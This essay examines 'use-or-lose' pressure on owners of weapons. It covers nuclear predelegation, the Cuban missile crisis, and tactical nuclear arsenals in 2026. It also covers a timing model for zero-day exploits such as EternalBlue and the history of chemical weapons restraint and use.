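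The policy was meant to ensure that the United States could respond even if it lost its leaders, which might deter an enemy from trying to kill them. But it also moved the decision towards people whose own forces would be under attack. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president.

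Kennedy left the arrangement in place, and Lyndon Johnson renewed it in 1964. In 1968 Johnson changed the emergency plans so that they no longer called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The history supports the premise that governments delegate authority over weapons they keep ready, since there would have been nothing to delegate if the weapons had stayed in depots at home. No commander used the authority, but the kind of attack the instructions described never took place.

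### Cuba, 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent missiles to Cuba that could reach American cities. It also sent about a hundred tactical nuclear warheads to help defend the island against an invasion. Roughly 80 were for short-range cruise missiles, 12 were for Luna battlefield rockets and 6 were bombs for light aircraft. American leaders saw some of the launchers in photographs but did not know the warheads had arrived. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, learned of them thirty years later.

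General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet troops. At a conference in Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, said that Pliyev had been free to use the tactical weapons if the Americans landed and he could not contact Moscow. Documents that became available later show that the defence ministry drafted such an order in September 1962, but that the minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it.

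On 22 October, hours before Kennedy announced that he knew about the missiles, the Soviet leadership discussed what to tell Pliyev. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, two historians who used the Soviet archives, found that it considered letting him use the tactical weapons but not the long-range ones. It finally ordered him to resist an invasion with everything except the nuclear weapons. On 27 October, when an American attack looked most likely, Malinovsky repeated that Pliyev could not use any nuclear weapon without Moscow's approval.

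The chance of losing the weapons was rising that week, and Moscow responded by tightening its control over them. A simple account of use-or-lose pressure would predict looser control. Khrushchev evidently thought a nuclear war with the United States would be worse than losing Cuba and every warhead on it, so his case belongs in the second row of the table.

As far as historians know, however, the tactical warheads had no coded locks, so his order did not physically prevent their use. Michael Dobbs, in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), describes Soviet crews moving cruise missiles at night to a position about 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantánamo. If the Americans had invaded and destroyed Pliyev's radio links, officers with working weapons would have had to decide whether to obey an order that was several days old.

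The most dangerous case was probably at sea. Four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow, the air was extremely hot, and the batteries were running down.

Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on B-59, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then talked to two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface. In Arkhipov's 1997 account, the crisis came after the submarine surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby. Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered a dive, but Arkhipov then realised that the Americans were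 only signalling. The popular story that three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused goes further than either account.

It is also unclear what Savitsky was allowed to do. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington, found that the captains remembered their instructions differently. One recalled an admiral telling them that they could fire the nuclear torpedo if the Americans put a hole in the hull. If that is right, the instruction predelegated the decision to fire to a captain who was about to lose both the weapon and his crew. Other evidence suggests that only Moscow could give the order to fire.

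Both versions of the B-59 story support the worry about officers at the front. Savitsky had a weapon, believed he was about to lose it and could not consult anyone who would have to bear the consequences of a wider war. A calmer colleague seems to have prevented its use, but that is not a reliable safeguard.

Soviet leaders could also withdraw the weapons, an option the inequality leaves out. After Khrushchev agreed to remove the long-range missiles, Fidel Castro hoped to keep the tactical weapons, which the Americans had not asked about. On 22 November, Khrushchev's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, told Castro that a Soviet law forbade transferring them, although no such law existed. The tactical warheads left Cuba about ten days later.

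### Proposals that presidents turned down

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald examines American decisions about nuclear use after 1945. Tannenwald argues that a taboo increasingly restrained American leaders. By "taboo" she means a shared belief that using a weapon is wrong in itself, whatever the military advantage.

Truman considered using the atomic bomb in Korea after China entered the war in late 1950, but did not use it. Eisenhower was more willing to do so. In February 1953 he suggested to the National Security Council that the area around Kaesong would be a good target for a tactical weapon. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In May the council approved a plan to expand the war with nuclear weapons if armistice talks failed, but the two sides signed an armistice in July.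 Nuclear weapons went unused in Korea because of Truman's restraint and, under Eisenhower, good luck or perhaps good diplomacy.

In 1954 communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. A Pentagon study concluded that three tactical atomic weapons could destroy the besiegers. Eisenhower later recalled rejecting the idea because he was horrified at the thought of using the bomb on Asians again within ten years, though his account may be self-serving. The garrison surrendered in May.

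American officials faced a similar question during their own war in Vietnam. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the American base at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, set up a small group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington told him to stop. Scientists advising the Pentagon had already studied using tactical nuclear weapons there and saw little benefit in it. Enemy troops moved in small groups under forest cover and offered few good targets. American troops lived in large bases and depended on a few ports, so they would be very exposed if the Soviet Union responded by giving its allies similar weapons.

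That study shows why it is hard to separate a taboo from ordinary calculation. Leaders worried about escalation, allies and a shortage of targets, and moral language can be a convenient way to express all of these worries. Tannenwald's case is most persuasive where officials complained about the taboo, as Dulles did, because people do not usually resent a restriction that doesn't affect them. In each of these wars, the United States could have used the weapons with little risk of immediate nuclear retaliation by the enemy it was fighting.

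The cases are weaker evidence about fear of losing the weapons, because the soldiers at Dien Bien Phu and Khe Sanh were in danger but American nuclear weapons were not. They do show that presidents saw very serious drawbacks to using nuclear weapons, even when it might have saved a battle. According to the inequality, when the drawbacks are that serious, the prospect of losing a weapon gives its owner no reason to fire it.

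Colin Powell, the senior American officer during the Gulf War of 1991, reached a similar view on practical grounds. He writes in his memoirs that Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, asked him to study nuclear options against Iraqi troops in the desert. Powell's staff found that seriously damaging a single armoured division would take many small nuclear weapons. He showed Cheney the result and had the study destroyed. He writes that the report confirmed any doubts he had about the practicality of nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

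### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

Powell also asked the Joint Staff, which serves the country's top officers, how useful tactical nuclear weapons were. According to Corin, the staff recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and prone to trouble, and because more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff, led by Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed this. Officers who might have had to guard, maintain and fire the shells wanted to be rid of them, although the usual account of a weapon's constituency has soldiers defending their equipment against civilians.

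An attempt by Soviet hardliners to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 settled the argument. For some days, American officials were unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They also feared that the Soviet Union would break up and leave tactical weapons, which were the easiest to steal, in the hands of several new states. In early September, President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for proposals. On 27 September, he announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ballistic missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines.

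Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar promises, which also covered nuclear mines. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and slightly extended them for Russia in January 1992. These announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the largest reduction in nuclear arsenals up to that time. Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton whose figures Corin reports, estimated that the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet total had been between 15,000 and 21,700, and Russia had about 3,590 in 2001.

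Fear of losing the weapons led both governments to pull them back in 1991. As in Cuba, the owners thought they might lose control of tactical weapons, had time to move them, and did so. The Soviet army, which shared this worry, started before the politicians and had withdrawn tactical weapons from most of the Soviet republics by early 1991.

Armies had other reasons to give up the weapons. The Warsaw Pact, whose tanks the American shells were supposed to stop, had dissolved in July 1991. Nuclear duties also took up soldiers' time with training and inspections. By 2001 the number of American units certified for nuclear work had fallen from 44 to 21 in the air force and from 200 to 38 in the navy. Both armies kept their main task, which was preparing for conventional war. The American air force valued its nuclear role more and kept its bombs.

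Sceptics argue that the initiatives only publicised reductions that would have happened anyway. The United States had already retired several tactical systems, and in 1999 Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said that the Russian weapons would have been declared obsolete and dismantled. The sceptics may be right about the numbers, but their argument does not explain why Bush acted within three weeks or why his cuts went deeper than the Joint Staff had proposed. Whether ageing weapons are replaced also matters for momentum, and in 1991 both armies stopped replacing old nuclear shells with new ones after forty years of doing so.

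The initiatives were weak because the two countries' promises were not legally binding and included no inspections. Even the American figures are confusing, since the United States was supposed to have 850 warheads for its Lance missile, but records show that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

### The tactical arsenals in 2026

Russia still has a far larger tactical arsenal than the United States. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 1,794 nonstrategic warheads, a category that includes air-defence as well as battlefield weapons. They have low confidence in this figure. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 100 American tactical bombs are at European air bases. The significant growth in Russia's tactical arsenal that the American military predicted five years ago has not happened.

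Few of these Russian warheads are for an army at the front. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table by Kristensen and colleagues, lists 767 for the navy, 488 for aircraft, and 307 for air, missile and coastal defence. The remaining 232 are for ground-launched missiles, whereas Corin's survey found that neither country's ground forces had any in 2001. The table includes no artillery shells, but it does include 72 warheads for the Oreshnik, a new missile with a range of perhaps 3,500 kilometres. Each has an estimated yield of 250 kilotons, more than fifteen times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

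Kristensen and colleagues think that Russia normally stores its tactical warheads apart from the launchers. They have seen no sign that crews keep warheads on the missiles, although President Vladimir Putin said in December 2024 that nonstrategic nuclear forces should be on "constant alert". An order from Putin also reportedly needs the agreement of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. These arrangements make it much harder for a frightened officer to fire a weapon than it was on B-59. But many of the stores are close to the launchers, so crews could bring the two together at short notice.

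Russia has also extended its nuclear forces into Belarus, closer to NATO. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said in 2024 that several dozen Russian nuclear weapons were there, and a storage site now looks nearly complete. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes how the two armies practised delivering mock warheads to Belarusian missile units in May 2026. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, reports that researchers used satellite images to identify a likely base for the Oreshnik missile at a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. Some analysts think the deployment in Belarus is mainly political and has little military use. Mironov (2026), in an article on the Oreshnik for the Russian site Vesti, reports that Belarus's foreign minister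 called it a forced response to militarisation in the European Union.

The war in Ukraine has provided a partial test of use-or-lose pressure. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases and are believed to have destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear missiles. Russia's published policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attack on critical military sites disrupts its ability to respond with them. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the attack. The inequality may explain this, since the bombers were a small part of a large arsenal and Russia could still retaliate without them. The incident is weak evidence of what Russia would do if most of its nuclear forces were in danger.

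American intelligence agencies similarly assessed in 2025 that Russia was "very unlikely" to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine unless its leaders saw an existential threat to the regime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

### The American argument over new tactical weapons

The United States may enlarge its tactical arsenal. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, previewed a review of nuclear strategy that will recommend more "rationally employable, limited options". The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) interprets this as a likely call for more types of tactical weapon. The navy already plans to deploy a nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032, and a draft Senate bill would authorise new air-launched and ground-launched weapons.

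Colby argues that a president whose only options would cause a catastrophe far out of proportion to the dispute may refuse to use them, and that an enemy who expects this will not be deterred. Peters and Glickman (2026) make the case in more detail in *The Nuclear Force of Necessity*. They think China might see a limited nuclear strike as insurance if an invasion of Taiwan went badly, and that American weapons able to answer in kind would take that insurance away. They want the United States to put nuclear warheads on two existing missiles and to station some of them forward, ready to fire at very short notice, because an enemy might achieve its aims first if a response took hours.

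The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) replies that more tactical weapons would signal an intention to use them, and that nobody can guarantee that a small nuclear strike would stay small. Supporters and opponents both expect a president to see fewer drawbacks to using a smaller weapon. Supporters think this will deter an enemy from starting a war, while opponents think it will make a president readier to fire once a war has started. Both effects could occur together, and nobody has a good way to measure which is larger.

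Heritage Foundation (2026) warns that an enemy could hit known air bases early in a war, which is an argument against relying on bombs stored there. Peters and Glickman, writing for the same organisation, counter that mobile launchers can survive, because Ukraine moved its air defence batteries in time to blunt Russia's first missile strikes in 2022. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because Ukraine could disperse its batteries without risking the loss of a nuclear warhead, whereas a nuclear unit needs guards, secure communications and permission to fire.

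Peters and Glickman also see an advantage in uncertainty about which submarines and aircraft carry nuclear weapons, because an enemy would have to watch them all. But an enemy that sank a submarine in a conventional war might unknowingly destroy nuclear weapons. The president might then have to decide whether the rest were about to be destroyed too.

Colby reportedly wants to give less weight to damage limitation, the requirement that American forces be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. This change could reduce use-or-lose pressure on other countries. As the Arms Control Association points out, the requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis. An American programme to destroy missiles on the ground raises p for their owner, who may decide to fire them. A country can therefore create use-or-lose pressure in its enemy even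 if its own weapons are safe.

### Software flaws that someone else may find

Use-or-lose pressure may be stronger for weapons whose use has few downsides for the attacker. A zero-day exploit, for example, breaks into a computer program through a flaw that the program's maker does not yet know about. The attacker loses this advantage if someone else finds the flaw and the maker repairs it.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple model of when to use such a tool. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does not use it now. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it now. The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain from using it today. The stakes vary from year to year, and the owner knows only the probability of each future level. A gain next year is worth a fraction d of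 the same gain today.

R is the tool's total expected worth. Using it now brings s + dSR, today's gain plus the value of possibly using it again. Waiting brings dPR, so the owner should use the tool when s is greater than d(P − S)R. High persistence (P) favours waiting because the tool will probably still be there when it matters more, while high stealth (S) favours use because using the tool does little to spoil it.

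Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, and d at 0.9. With persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4, the tool is worth 5.77, and the threshold is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the owner should use it on a roll of 3 or more. If persistence falls to 0.1 and stealth to 0.05, the threshold drops below 1, and the owner should use the tool at once, even on a roll of 1. The owner should wait longer when rare events have much higher stakes than ordinary ones.

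The model fits the Stuxnet worm, which damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and escaped detection for 17 months. Stuxnet used four zero-day exploits. If it needed all four, and each had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting would be only 66 per cent. That would have given its makers, apparently the United States and Israel, a reason to hurry. They had a strong reason to act early even without that risk, because they wanted to delay Iran before it could build a bomb.

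Owners do not always behave as the model recommends. In 2010, for example, China halted exports of rare-earth minerals to pressure Japan, which had arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in mines elsewhere. China's near-monopoly would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that it acted too soon. The model is more useful for clarifying the choice than for predicting what governments will do, because there are only a handful of cases and researchers have to judge the stakes afterwards.

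The model also omits every drawback of using the tool except losing it. That omission would be absurd for a nuclear weapon but is often close to accurate for computer espionage, where the victim may never notice and seldom goes to war. This difference explains why use-or-lose pressure can affect hackers while presidents resist it. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that as more people searched for software flaws, each flaw would stay usable for less time and its owner would use it sooner. The same reasoning applies when AI models do the searching.

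It is unclear how quickly a secret software flaw stops being useful. In one set of cited figures, other researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of flaws in two web browsers within three years. At that rate, an owner can wait to use a flaw, and may be tempted to keep it for years without telling the software's maker.

The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service, had used EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. Officials had debated whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, the Post reported. The agency kept using the tool because the intelligence it produced was too good to give up. EternalBlue had high stealth, so the NSA could use it repeatedly without losing it.

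When the NSA learned that someone had stolen EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. It still worked against many organisations because they had not installed the patch. Axelrod and Iliev had noted that about 30 per cent of published flaws remained unpatched a month later. In May the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June the NotPetya attack, which the United States attributed to the Russian military, also used it and caused damage that American officials put at about $10 billion.

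## Why some chemical stockpiles went unused and others did not

Chemical weapons allow comparisons that nuclear weapons do not, because armies have used them in some wars and left them in storage in others. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the French lines. Britain retaliated with chlorine in September. By 1918 the armies had released roughly 120,000 tons of chemical agents, which by the usual estimates killed about 90,000 people and injured more than a million.

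After the First World War, governments prepared to use gas again in the next one. By rough estimates, the United States had made about 135,000 tons by 1945, Germany 70,000, Britain 40,000 and Japan 7,500, which together is about twice what all the armies had used in the First World War. Germany's share included some 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that its enemies did not have. Yet Germany, Britain and the United States never used gas on one another's armies. A horror of gas cannot explain Hitler's restraint, since his government was murdering millions of people in gas chambers.

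### Fear of retaliation

The usual explanation for why chemical stockpiles went unused in World War II is deterrence. Britain and Germany promised each other at the start of the war not to use gas first, and each was ready to retaliate if the other did. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against Soviet troops. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) recounts that this promise horrified the British chiefs of staff, who had no way to check a Soviet report of a German attack.

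A mistaken belief about Allied nerve agents helped deter Germany from using its own. In May 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, and in larger amounts, but they had none. Germany also had practical reasons to hold back. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of the newest agents were not in deliverable form when the war began, that Germany was winning without them, and that it later ran short of raw materials.

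Fear of retaliation alone does not explain why gas went unused. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though both expected to suffer in return. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, ask why the prospect of gas should have been any more frightening than fire raids or submarine attacks on civilian shipping. They also list wars in which a country with chemical weapons did not use them despite facing no threat of chemical retaliation, including the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the American war in Vietnam.

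The spring of 1945 is also hard to reconcile with use-or-lose pressure, which should have been strongest then because Germany was about to lose its gas and its leaders had little left to protect. But the German high command worried that an accident might give the Allies an excuse to start a gas war, and it gave chemical stocks top priority for scarce transport to move them out of the way. On 18 April an accident at a depot contaminated the land for 20 kilometres around. Officers then recommended telling the Allies where the remaining stocks were, but Hitler forbade it. One historian whom Legro cites suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks in the last weeks and that his subordinates did not carry them out. If so, the people closest to the weapons were more cautious than the head of government, whereas the usual worry is that frightened officers at the front will use them.

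### Armies that did not want the weapon

Between the wars, governments condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas as inhumane. When war came, Britain and Germany wanted to avoid all three, although they thought all three useful. They soon abandoned the limits on submarines and bombing but kept the limit on gas. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. The German navy saw attacks on trade as a central part of its work, and the Royal Air Force had spent twenty years preparing to bomb the enemy's homeland, but no one with comparable influence had made a career of gas warfare.

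British officers remembered gas from the trenches as a nuisance that brought civilian chemists into military affairs. The British army put its director of artillery in charge of chemical weapons, but artillery officers seemed to care more about their horses than about gas. The German army planned to win by moving fast, and gas would have clogged its supply lines and contaminated ground that its own tanks needed to cross.

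Accidents are a good test of this account, because they gave each side an excuse to start a gas war if it wanted one. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard agent and killed several Germans. The German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and a senior general stopped the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda. In 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. Their superiors concluded that someone might have dropped a single gas bomb, and did not pursue the matter. When reports in 1942 left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, the British army likewise preferred to say nothing, partly because a gas war might spread to India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

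Legro compared his account with rival theories over seven cases involving submarines, bombing and gas. His account, based on military culture, correctly predicted whether an unintended incident would occur or lead to escalation in all seven, while the traditional view that armies always push for more force was right in three. This result somewhat overstates his theory's success, because he already knew what each service had done when he described its culture. The RAF is also difficult for the theory to explain, because its ideas suited gas well enough but it showed no interest in using it. Legro attributes this to the RAF's fear that gas would take money and bomb space from explosives. His explanation is plausible, and it suggests that an organisation's commitment to one weapon can keep another from being used.

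Armies may have left their gas unused because they judged, correctly, that it was a poor weapon. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, an essay on a military history blog, argues that well-trained mobile armies gain little from it. A mask and protective suit cost about $500, less than a rifle, but no gear a soldier can wear will stop a large bomb. Gas also slows the side that uses it. The essay says the users have mostly been weaker armies fighting other weak armies or terrorising civilians, and names Iraq and Syria as the main ones since 1918.

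The argument that gas is useless is persuasive for two well-equipped armies in open country, but less so for soldiers in caves, where gas sinks and lingers, or for villagers without masks. Price and Tannenwald note that experts have never agreed that gas is useless, and that military staffs have often judged it favourably. In July 1944, for example, British planners concluded that gas might help break the German lines if the Allied advance stalled.

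### How gas became taboo

The political scientist Richard Price traces the taboo on chemical weapons partly to luck. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although no such shell yet existed. The delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, diplomats could present a new ban as a restatement of the old one.

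After 1918, groups with a stake in chemical weapons helped make them harder to use. The American and British chemical industries wanted tariffs, and the armies' chemical departments wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts. According to Price and Tannenwald, both campaigned by exaggerating how terrible future gas attacks would be. The public believed them and demanded a ban. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete prohibition. That treaty never came into force, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

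In Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or not taboo* (2013), Price writes that all weapons are awful, and he does not claim that gas is worse than the others. He argues that the taboo on gas has had a drawback, because it makes "conventional" weapons seem normal. American soldiers on the Pacific islands burned Japanese troops alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some of their superiors regarded gas as illegitimate for the same purpose.

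Legro and Price disagree mainly about why armies neglected gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that the ban kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, so the armies' lack of preparation was itself an effect of the taboo. There is some evidence for this in Germany, where, according to *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995), legal restraints were at least partly responsible for the low priority planners gave to gas. But governments had also condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, and the services that wanted to do these things did them. The condemnation probably mattered most where the armed forces were already unenthusiastic.

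Past restraint in using chemical weapons later became a reason for further restraint. At a 1990 Senate hearing on Iraq, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, though nobody in the room knew why he hadn't.

### Churchill's minute of July 1944

In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. On 6 July Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to think "very seriously" about using poison gas. He would use it only if it were a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He wanted a cold-blooded calculation and considered moral objections absurd because, he said, everybody had used gas in the First World War. He compared the change in attitudes since then to the changing length of women's skirts.

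Britain had made its gas for retaliation, and Germany had not used any, so Churchill was considering a use that Britain's original policy had ruled out. He had a stock ready and a new enemy weapon to answer. Possession might be expected to lead to use in these conditions, but the idea went no further than a staff study. The chiefs replied at the end of the month that a gas war would hinder the Allied armies in France and bring retaliation against British civilians. Led by the RAF, they also did not want gas to displace explosive and incendiary bombs, which they said had proved effective. Churchill was unconvinced, but complained that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time.

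This case supports all three explanations. The chiefs feared retaliation and preferred the weapons they knew, and Churchill counted the churches among his opponents. Military opposition seems to have been decisive, because Churchill was willing to ignore the moral objections and had accepted the risk of retaliation when he raised the question. If the air force had wanted to use gas, he would probably have found it much easier to argue for.

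Britain had come closer to using gas in 1940. That June, General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard agent on German troops if they landed on British beaches. One of his officers, Major General Henderson, protested that some people would wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill still supported preparations, and the government might well have used gas if Germany had invaded. Price therefore attributes the taboo's survival partly to luck, because the circumstances most likely to break it never arose.

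### The United States and Japan

American leaders had fewer reasons for restraint in the Pacific. Japan had a small stock of gas and could not reach American cities with it. Its troops fought from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective. On Iwo Jima in early 1945, about 21,000 defenders held out for five weeks and killed nearly 7,000 Americans.

Franklin Roosevelt detested gas and announced in June 1943 that the United States would use it only if an enemy did so first. He died in April 1945. In late May the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, suggested to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that American forces might use gas on isolated pockets of Japanese resistance. Marshall considered gas no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, and thought the army could deal with public opposition. Staff officers continued to study the idea, but Japan surrendered before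 anyone had to decide.

Deterrence is a weak explanation for this case, but it has some force because Japan could have used more gas against China. Roosevelt's personal opposition was important for most of the war, which supports the taboo explanation insofar as he believed in the taboo. But Marshall's proposal suggests that this belief was weakening as casualties rose, and the war ended before anyone could see how much it had weakened.

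The simple claim that possessing a weapon creates pressure to use it is hard to reconcile with what the United States did in 1945. By August it had a huge stock of gas, some of it years old, and at most a handful of atomic bombs, yet it used only the bombs. Unlike gas, the bomb was not covered by a treaty or remembered with disgust from an earlier war, and the Manhattan Project had much more influence than the army's chemical branch.

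### What the soldiers thought

Most evidence about attitudes to gas comes from leaders, but in 1944 the US Army also surveyed a representative sample of its enlisted soldiers in Hawaii. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses the survey, which has since been declassified. Up to 91 per cent of the soldiers supported using chemical weapons against Japan, including 67 per cent who would use them only in retaliation and 24 per cent who favoured using them first.

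Only a quarter of these men favoured using gas first, fewer than one might expect in a total war against an enemy that had used gas in China. People well below the rank of president had also come to believe that gas should be used only in retaliation. The taboo was mostly against using gas first, though, since nearly everyone would have used it once the other side had.

The survey also provides rare evidence on whether familiarity with a weapon makes people readier to use it. The army had begun exposing some recruits to tear gas in training, and those recruits were less supportive of using chemical weapons. Berkowitz and LePage's experiment, by contrast, had suggested that seeing a weapon can make people more aggressive. Perhaps exposure to tear gas had a different effect because it made recruits think about being attacked. The finding suggests that armies can train people to be more reluctant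 to use chemical weapons, but it is weak evidence about the staff of a weapons programme, because the recruits suffered the weapon's effects and had no stock of their own to look after.

### The harbour at Bari

The Allies kept gas near the front so they could retaliate, and that decision led to deaths even though no one ordered the gas to be used. In late 1943 the American ship *John Harvey* arrived at the Italian port of Bari with a secret cargo of 2,000 mustard bombs, each weighing 100 pounds. On 2 December German aircraft raided the harbour and hit the ship. The mustard mixed with oil on the water, where sailors were swimming for their lives, and a cloud of it drifted over the town.

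The doctors did not know that the survivors had been exposed to mustard agent, and left many of them in contaminated clothes for hours. More than 600 soldiers and sailors went to hospital with mustard injuries, and over 80 of them died. Legro reports that about 1,000 civilians also died at Bari, though nobody knows how many died from the gas and how many from the bombs. Allied commanders imposed strict censorship and let medical reports describe the injuries only in general terms. When they realised that they could not keep the accident secret, they prepared a statement that called it "a calculated risk".

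Bari is a clear example of harm caused by keeping chemical weapons ready for use. The bombs were in the harbour rather than in the United States because a threat to retaliate is believable only if the weapons are close enough to use. Secrecy about the bombs, meant to avoid alarming Germany into a gas attack of its own, made the injuries worse.

A similar accident at the Anzio beachhead, south of Rome, could have had wider consequences when a German shell hit an Allied ammunition dump and released gas that drifted towards the German lines. According to a British official's later recollection, the Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. Stocks can also injure people long after the war they were made for. In 2003 workers in the Chinese city of Qiqihar dug up drums of mustard agent that the Japanese army had abandoned in 1945.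 One person died and more than 40 were injured.

### Who used gas, and against whom

The table sets owners that used lethal chemical weapons beside owners that did not.

| Owner | Enemy | Could the enemy reply in kind or worse? | Did the owner use lethal gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan | China, 1937–45 | No | Yes |
| Germany | Britain and the United States, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
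| United States | Japan, 1941–45 | Only weakly | No |
| Egypt | Yemeni royalists, 1963–67 | No | Yes |
| Egypt | Israel, 1967 and 1973 | Probably | No |
| United States | North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, 1965–73 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | Afghan resistance, 1979–89 | No | No firm evidence |
| Iraq | Iran, 1983–88 | Hardly | Yes |
| Iraq | American-led coalition, 1991 | Yes | No |
| Syria | Rebels and civilians, from 2012 | No | Yes |

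In every case of use in the table, the victims could not retaliate with comparable weapons. The Egyptian and Iraqi pairs are especially useful because the owner stayed the same and only the enemy changed. Egyptian aircraft dropped mustard and phosgene on villages in Yemen that supported the deposed king, but Egypt did not use gas in its wars with Israel. Price records that before the Gulf War of 1991, an American intelligence officer expected the fighting to be chemical "probably from the very first hour". Iraq still had gas but did not use it against the coalition.

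The First World War is the main exception, since Britain and France could retaliate within months. Germany had the world's leading chemical industry and may have expected its advantage to last longer.

The United States and apparently the Soviet Union refrained from using gas against enemies who could not retaliate in kind, so an enemy's weakness does not make its use inevitable. Price and Tannenwald think the taboo helps to explain where it was broken. The ban of 1899 applied only between the states that had signed it, and Europeans continued to see gas as unacceptable between "civilised" nations but less so elsewhere. Italy argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans in July 1988 that they lived on "a civilized continent" and might see the matter differently. But even states that used gas no longer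 defended it in principle. Germany had claimed in 1915 that gas was no crueller than shells, whereas Iraq denied using it until the last year of its war and then said that it supported the general ban.

### Whether the users had built gas for that purpose

Iraq made its gas for the war with Iran and mostly used it there. It began research in the 1970s, but made most of the gas after it had invaded Iran and the war had turned against it. The gas was meant to stop Iranian infantry, who attacked in large numbers with poor protection. Iraq later declared that it had used about 1,800 tons of mustard agent and several hundred tons of nerve agents. In March 1988 it also attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, in Iraq, and killed thousands of civilians. This attack is better evidence of a programme's targets widening, since the victims were not the soldiers the gas was made to stop.

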